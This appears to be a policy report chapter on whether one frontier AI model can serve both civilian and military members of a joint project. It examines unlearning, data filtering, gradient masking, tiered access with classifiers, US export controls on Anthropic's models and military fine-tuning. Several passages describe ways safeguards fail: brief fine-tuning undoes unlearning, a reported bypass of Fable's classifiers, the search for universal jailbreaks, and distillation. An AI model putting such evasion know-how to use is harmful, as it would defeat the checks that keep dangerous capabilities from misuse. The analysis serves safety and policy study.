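Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep, then trains it a little more. In one method, *circuit breaking*, this extra training disrupts the model's internal activity on the first set of examples and keeps it steady on the second. This might appeal to a joint project, which could train one full model and make a civilian copy without paying for a second main training run.

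Unfortunately, the effect is shallow. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have consistently undone the existing techniques. Even when they trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge. A hospital that adapted an unlearned model to its own records might accidentally bring back the missing knowledge. A possible explanation from earlier research is that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leave the capability itself in place.

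Circuit breaking did have one advantage over filtering, in that it made it harder for a model to use a dangerous fact supplied in the user's request. Using both gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The team also added false biology to the training data so that the model would learn the wrong facts, but this did not reliably help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

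### Knowledge in a removable part

In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a *gradient*, a set of small corrections that can change weights anywhere in the network. A model's knowledge of viruses therefore ends up mixed with everything else it knows. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling where the corrections go. The developer reserves a region of the network for a subject, directs the corrections from texts on that subject to that region, and deletes it after training.

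Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme and their colleagues developed this into *selective gradient masking*, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues describe in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In their main experiment they trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their method has five steps:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer. They set aside one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main component.
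2. Sort the texts into those that a classifier labels as biology, those that are clearly something else, and a large unlabelled remainder.
3. When the model trains on a biology text, calculate all the corrections but apply only those to the reserved part.
4. When it trains on a text that is clearly not biology, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it. Train on the unlabelled texts in the normal way.
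5. At the end, set every number in the reserved part to zero.

The method improves on filtering in how it handles unlabelled texts. Some of these contain biology that the classifier missed, and a model trained on filtered data would learn it in full. With gradient masking, the reserved part already handles biology, so most of the corrections from the missed passages go there too. The team measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they meant to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

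Shilov and colleagues also compared how much biology text each version of the Wikipedia model needed to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

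The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models had to learn much of the subject again. Gradient masking slowed general training by 5–6%. It also produced two models from one training run, the full one before deletion and the reduced one after it. A project could give vaccine researchers the full model and release the reduced one to the public, but somebody would still have to guard the full model.

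These models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models and had a simpler design. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts gradient masking to this design, starting from an already trained model. It reserves some experts for hazardous knowledge and lets hazardous text change only those experts and the routers. General text trains the other experts while the reserved ones are unavailable, so that the hazardous knowledge the others already hold decays. Developers can then remove the reserved experts.

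The parts of the model that every token passes through stay frozen. If a capability depends largely on those shared parts, moving knowledge between experts will presumably leave much of that capability in place. This may not matter much for facts about one family of viruses, but it would matter a good deal for the ability to read a program and work out where it fails.

### Facts and skills

Filtering has worked better on some things than others. Other teams filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. A skill such as programming differs from both because a model can build it up from millions of harmless documents.

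Some subjects involve both facts and skills. To know which mutations let a flu virus spread between mammals, a model needs particular facts that are hard to deduce from general biology. Understanding explosives is closer to a skill. An article in the CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that a system trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosive material, because both draw on the same competence.

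Hacking depends even more on skill, since Mythos Preview became good at it without security training. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble them into a complete one. Programmers also assemble parts into something that works, so there is no obvious body of text to leave out of the training data.

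In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the most direct test so far, on a model near the frontier. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks. The company removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

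Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without the security material, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score therefore rose by 48 points without the security material, compared with 57 points with it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from other sources, most likely better coding and reasoning.

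There are two reasons not to dismiss the filtering. The released model failed twice as often as the full one, on 19% of tasks compared with 9.5%. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer who filtered from the beginning might remove more. But K3 scored only 33.3%, and the later training raised that to 81% even without the security material.

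The cut apparently did little harm to the model's ordinary work. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That is good for users, but the model also kept most of its hacking ability, which is rather worrying for anyone hoping to separate hacking from coding.

Statistical studies also find that capabilities tend to rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared dozens of open models and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in their scores on standard benchmarks. They interpreted the factors as general ability, reasoning and programming. Such studies compare models whose developers weren't trying to hold back a particular skill, so Moonshot's comparison is better evidence about deliberate removal, even though it covers only one model.

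The strongest evidence that a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability comes from Kimi K3. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested it on exploit development, and it scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the American testing body, had considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

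The Decoder links K3's weakness at hacking to an American accusation that Moonshot trained it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, K3 may have learned coding from Fable without learning hacking, because Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests. That would be an easy way to separate the two skills, but the separation lasted only until K3.1 Pro arrived three months later.

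Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the gap between K3 and the best closed models had less to do with basic security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a result. Training for long coding projects improves all three of these abilities.

A model's hacking ability does not improve at exactly the same rate as its other abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Developers may therefore be able to speed up or delay a particular skill. So far, there is little evidence that they can keep it at the level of an older model while the model's other skills improve.

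### Weapons, hacking and intelligence

How much of this helps a joint civilian project depends on which military work its members want to keep out.

*Weapons knowledge* is the most promising case. A developer can identify much of the biology relevant to weapons, leave it out of the training data and still have a model that knows ordinary biology. Details of nuclear weapon design should be easier still to leave out, since governments classify most of them, so they should rarely appear in public text. Conventional explosives and chemical weapons are harder because general chemistry covers much of what someone needs to know to make them. Even a filtered model can use weapons information that it finds by searching the web or reading the user's files.

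Finding software flaws is the same work for a cyber attacker and a defender, but writing an exploit is somewhat more specific to attack. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the company rates exploit development as high-risk with some benign uses, and flaw detection as a task whose uses are frequently benign. The Chinese government appears to see a similar difference. In October it proposed to ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious software but only restrict tools that find flaws automatically, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) relays from Reuters. A developer could aim its filter at exploit writing alone, but Moonshot's test measured that skill, and removal left the score at 81%. The ability to run a long intrusion is even harder to isolate, because it depends mostly on planning and persistence.

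*Intelligence analysis* requires almost no specifically military capability that a developer could remove. Suppose an agency gives a model 4,000 intercepted messages and asks which of them concern the same shipment. The model has to translate, match names with different spellings, identify conflicting dates and report its confidence. A customs office or a newspaper would need the same skills. The messages supply the secret facts, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on them. A developer could leave out the names of military units or the silhouettes of aircraft, but the agency could supply both from its own catalogues. Military planning is similar, since a model that can schedule deliveries to 30 hospitals can schedule fuel for a brigade.

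| Military function | What it mainly draws on | How separable from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and nuclear weapons knowledge | Specific facts from a small share of documents | Largely, if the user cannot supply the facts |
| Chemical weapons and explosives | Some specific facts, much general chemistry | Partly |
| Writing exploits | General coding, with some security training | Slightly |
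| Finding flaws and running long cyber operations | General coding, planning and persistence | Hardly at all |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | General reading and reasoning, with facts supplied by the user | Not in any useful way |

The ratings become less certain further down the table. Several teams have tried to remove knowledge of biology and one has published a trial of removing hacking skills, but none of these experiments involved removing skill at analysis. The rating for analysis is based on what analysis involves and on the finding that filtered models can use facts they are given.

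### The price, and the time it buys

Filtering removes useful material along with the dangerous. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flagged should have been. The rest was harmless text, probably much of it biology. In their own Wikipedia experiment, removing the biology articles also made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Rathi and Radford used medicine only as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but their result shows how completely successful filtering of a subject would affect civilian users. Their chat model answered common health questions correctly a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

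Filtering dangerous material out of a model often does the most harm to people doing protective work. A vaccine laboratory needs to know how a virus spreads, and a security team may have to write an exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could leave dangerous facts out of the model and give trusted users a separate database of them. This relies on the filtered model being able to use facts it is given. It wouldn't help the security team, because the model would lack the skill to write exploits.

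Members of a joint project would also have to agree on what to leave out. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to remove hazardous material can remove anything else. A keyword filter can delete text about a particular historical event, and a trained classifier can remove a whole viewpoint. Members that fought each other within living memory might disagree about whether a text on a massacre, an insurgency or a border war is military material. A government could also add documents that embarrass it to the list of hazardous material, and its partners would have trouble noticing if they never saw what was deleted.

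People who favour partial removal reply that it can be useful without being complete. Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that advance the overall frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to Maier, the company wants such capability to spread gradually. Open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. Because repaired flaws stay repaired, each month in which defenders have the better tools leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find.

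The argument is sound, but the time gained on hacking looks short. Moonshot's score rose by 57 points from K3 to the full version of K3.1 Pro in about three months. At that rate, the 9.5 points it gave up amount to two or three weeks of progress, or perhaps a month or more if gains become harder near the top of the scale. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's own count scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the trimmed Kimi. The leading closed models' overall lead over open ones is shrinking too. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the beginning of 2025.

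For biological weapons the delay could be much longer, because finding or creating the missing data takes expertise. But the delay protects mainly against criminals and terrorists. A government that wanted to break a civilian-only agreement would employ weapons scientists and own classified records, so it would already have the data that had been filtered out.

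## Can one model serve both sides if access is restricted?

Developers have not found a way to remove most of a model's hacking ability from its weights. A joint project could instead leave the ability in place and control who may use it. All members would use one set of weights on guarded servers, with different safeguards for different users. The service might help a hospital's programmers repair a scheduling system but refuse to write them an exploit, while a vetted security team could get both kinds of help. Anthropic launched an arrangement of this kind in June 2026, and an American government order halted it three days later.

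### Filters, vetted users and records

Anthropic trains its public version, Fable, to decline some dangerous requests, but it also relies heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the service sends the request to a weaker model and notifies the user.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block security requests that are plainly harmful, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. This annoys users, but it means that somebody who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only tasks that are not very dangerous.

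A classifier that reads a conversation cannot verify who is typing, so Anthropic also vets some users and lifts safeguards for them. It started doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave an early version of Mythos to companies and institutions that defend important software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it also planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep those on hacking. A joint project could likewise have more than two tiers and give each group of users only the capabilities it needs.

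Anthropic also keeps a mandatory 30-day record of everything users send to these models and receive from them, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. An intelligence agency is unlikely to want a foreign operator to hold a month of its questions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an alternative, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay on the customer's own systems. That would protect the agency's secrets better, but its partners would have to trust monitoring that relies on records the agency itself stores.

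These measures reduce the model's usefulness to most civilian users much less than removing knowledge from the weights would. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Biologists are affected more, because at launch the weaker model handled most requests about biology and chemistry. Safeguards can also hinder public bodies. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a way around its restrictions.

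The safeguards are strong but not perfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it notices an attacker in time.

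These restrictions work only if a trusted party holds the weights, since a member with its own copy could run the model without classifiers or records. The holder must also watch for *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Members have to trust the holder because it can use the unrestricted model as it likes, may be able to read what others ask, and has to obey the government of the country where it operates.

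### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule took effect immediately and applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

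Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert a product to military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The letter named this risk, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

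The department often sends such private letters to companies that sell chips to China, but they usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if they handed over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power.

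In a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked for the factual basis for the order and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department ended the controls within weeks, apparently before any court had ruled on them.

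### How serious was the bypass?

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The two sides described its importance very differently. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have broken through Mythos's safeguards. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

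Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, called the findings minor and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later tests supported its view that the findings were minor. Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the only exploit in the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI, the testing body in Lutnick's department, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

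Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government never published evidence that the bypass was more serious. It looks minor based on public information. The government's broader concern is harder to dismiss. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a better way past Fable's safeguards could give any member of the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

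### Who got the models back

Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Selected American organisations, with talks on adding others |

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos again, but Fable stayed unavailable. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which suggests that the government had more confidence in a short list of known users than in the classifiers that restricted public use of the same weights.

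The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. As conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

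Europe's access depended on these negotiations. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had brief access to Mythos 5, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe, but lost it when everyone else did. The exemption of 26 June covered American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on restoring its international partners' access. The order made no exception for NATO, even though the United States is its most powerful member. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

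The arrangement continues in the November 2026 versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has also extended its verification programme for security teams to two cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so vetted users can get advanced hacking capabilities without using the most expensive model.

### Limits written into a contract

A provider could instead let armed forces use the model under a contract that forbids certain uses. Anthropic set such terms for the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they worked.

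American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in versions built for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

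Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. Once it had supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The national security versions gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If analysts had used Claude to search Americans' phone records, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

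In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. A department official later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that the department would have had to call the company for permission in real time.

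On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would label the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without limits. As the judge later noted, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally applied the label.

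Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under the first law as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it for use.

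On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The ruling lets the defence department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full court to review the decision (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

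Even during the dispute, other parts of the government discussed Mythos with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using it. The label therefore seems to have had more to do with the contract's terms than with doubt about what the model could do.

The dispute shows that a contractual limit could cause serious trouble for a joint project even if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic could not have stopped a forbidden use, but the department still found the limits intolerable, partly because the next version of the model might have had restrictions built in. An army would have more reason to worry if its supplier were a board of foreign governments, any of which might press for new limits after an unpopular war. The army would be even less willing to call the board for an exception.

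Contractual limits might survive if they covered only uses that every member had already renounced. Even then, members would have to rely on each other's word, as Canada relied on India's when it supplied India with a research reactor.

### The host's power over the members

The Commerce Department's June order put Fable and Mythos under the same export rule, rather than treating Fable as civilian and Mythos as military. The department also kept Fable, the public version, unavailable for longer. Treating them alike was defensible, because only the safeguards keep a Fable user from doing most of what a Mythos user can do. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A joint project that gave hospitals a restricted version of a powerful model should expect some governments to regard that version as military technology too.

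The order also sorted users by nationality rather than purpose. A hospital in Munich would have needed a licence to check its own software for flaws, while an American advertising agency would have needed none if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. In a joint project, most users would be foreigners to the host country, so a similar order could cut off almost every member at once. The host could do this without force, by writing to the operator as Lutnick did, and could rely on its own courts to give it considerable latitude on national security.

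Splitting the encrypted weights among the members, as Forethought proposes, might stop the host from running the model alone, but the host could still order the operator to shut the service down. If members kept complete copies in several countries, no single government could end everyone's access, but each government with a copy could remove the model's safeguards for its own armed forces.

A treaty could oblige the host not to interfere with the service. It would probably need an exception for emergencies, since a government is unlikely to give up the power to stop a model it believes attackers are about to misuse. The host would then be the first to decide what counted as an emergency. The members could at least demand to see the evidence and set a short deadline for an independent review. Anthropic's foreign customers had neither of these protections in June.

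People who favour access tiers can reply that the system recovered quickly. The government lifted its controls in less than three weeks, and the same arrangement is still operating two versions later. The episode also showed an advantage of central control. When officials worried about a weakness, one company could withdraw the model, fix the classifier and give every user the improved version, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

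This is a good argument for keeping the weights in one place, but it gives foreign members less reassurance. The order came three days after the launch, before many people could have come to depend on either model. A similar order would do more damage to a hospital that had built a year of security work around one of them. A nuclear power station that loses its fuel supplier can usually run for months on the fuel already in the reactor, whereas users of a remote model lose access as soon as the operator switches it off.

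The recovery also came through talks between Anthropic and the American government alone. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It made no comparable promises to the European bodies that had lost access. OpenAI also came under pressure, and in the same month it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

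Allies that trust the host may still find these terms acceptable, especially if they cannot afford a frontier model of their own. They could reduce the risk by keeping a weaker model on their own territory for essential work. Anthropic's customers had a similar fallback in June because the order left its older models available, but access to those models also depended on the United States.

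## Would national military work use the shared model or a separate one?

A government that joins a shared civilian project but keeps its defence work national must decide which model its armed forces will use. It can adapt the shared model at home, but then the joint project ends up supplying every member's military. Or it can train a separate frontier model, which takes billions of dollars and the same chips and researchers that the joint project needs. A strict civilian-only rule would prevent the first option, but the armed forces would still want a model.

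### Adapting the shared model at home

The simplest way to use secret material with a shared model is to include it in the request. An analyst could paste in intercepted messages and get an answer without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning on classified data does change the weights. For example, a navy could train the model on 20 years of patrol reports until it could interpret the navy's abbreviations and identify the usual routes of particular foreign ships.

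The US Defense Department wants AI models to train on classified data as well as read it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 story in MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models in specially approved data centres. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed.

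A model trained on secrets can repeat them, so a ministry could hardly share it with foreign partners. Sharing it within the country is risky too. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* cites a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that if the whole department used one such model, staff without the right clearance might get classified information out of it.

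Defence suppliers already offer this kind of arrangement. In *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, Addad, Blanchette and colleagues describe how the French company Thales would do it. Several countries pool money and expertise to train a base model on public or anonymised data, and each then fine-tunes its own version. A country can also do a final round of training alone, on data it will not show even to Thales. The company has an interest in making this sound easy, but each step is technically ordinary.

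However, a customer country can choose to let Thales add some of that country's military data to the version that Thales's home country uses. If a civilian project allowed this, military material would gradually accumulate in its shared weights. To prevent that, the project would need a rule that ministries may receive weights but may not send anything back.

A ministry can also leave the shared weights alone and attach an *add-on module*, a small set of extra numbers. Suppose one layer of the model contains a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. In the widely used LoRA method, the ministry freezes W and trains two narrow grids, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. The model then calculates with

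W + BA

The two narrow grids hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The ministry could keep them on its own classified network, and the shared model would look no different to anyone else.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version that uses the mixture-of-experts design. The owners of private data train whole sections of a model separately and combine them later.

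1. A developer trains a general model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the public expert, freezes the original and the rest of the model, and trains only the duplicate on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that helps the router recognise which tokens the new expert should handle.
4. Somebody combines the experts and the lists into one model, without further training and without seeing anyone's data.

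The separately trained experts can be combined because they all learned to work with the same frozen public model. Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven collections of text, including news, computer code and academic papers. Their largest model had 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion at a time. The combined model scored on average 41% higher than the public model alone across 31 tests. Owners can withdraw an expert at any time, which removes the influence of its data.

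An army could train its own expert in a sealed facility and attach it to the shared model. Close allies could exchange experts without exchanging the intelligence reports used to train them, though an expert might still reveal some of what the reports contain. But none of the test data was military, and the models were far smaller than frontier models. An expert also works only with the public model it was trained with, so the army would have to train a new one whenever the project released a new base model.

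All these methods except putting material in the request need access to the weights. A defence ministry would want a copy in its own data centre, because few armed forces would send their secrets to one run by a foreign operator. Members can keep the weights in one guarded place, where model safeguards still apply, or let their defence ministries adapt the model in private, but it is hard to see how they could do both.

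### What armed forces already do

The American and Chinese armed forces both get their most capable models from companies that also serve civilians. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the US military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The prototypes were for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

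The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, by which time the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). All three handle sensitive but unclassified work. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks.

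The military also wants looser model safeguards than the public gets. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use by February. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract clause that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement hours later. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon had asked for such a model.

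Chinese military units advertise for similar systems. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement notices. In one from August 2025, a unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key facts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to produce propaganda. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

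The latest findings come from a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published in November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military part. In October 2024, the Chinese military was seeking Zhipu's GLM models for an office network where staff could adapt them for local use. In January 2026, it wanted servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In another notice, it sought DeepSeek for a cyber operations training site, with support for "intelligent attack".

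Procurement notices show what units wanted to buy, but not necessarily what they received or how well it worked. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, some powerful Chinese institutions support its use while others remain sceptical. But the notices leave little doubt that Chinese units look to commercial laboratories for models. To McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge, these laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models.

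A military can benefit from a model without having its weights. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. A member of a shared project could likewise train military systems on the civilian model's outputs.

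### One supplier for every army

If members' armed forces adapt the shared model, each member helps to equip all the others. This is a particular problem for neutral countries such as Switzerland, which CFG would like to be an early member of its joint AI laboratory. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. It could refuse because Germany had agreed, when it bought the ammunition, not to re-export it without permission. If the German army fine-tuned a jointly owned model that Germany already held, Switzerland would have no shipment to stop.

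The Hague Conventions of 1907 forbid neutral governments from supplying war material to a country at war, but do not oblige them to stop private companies from selling it. A neutral member of a joint project could not easily rely on this exception, because it would be one of the governments supplying the model, though it is unclear whether a general-purpose model counts as war material. The neutral government could insist that its money pay only for civilian work, but this would be largely symbolic, since a single training run would produce the weights for both uses.

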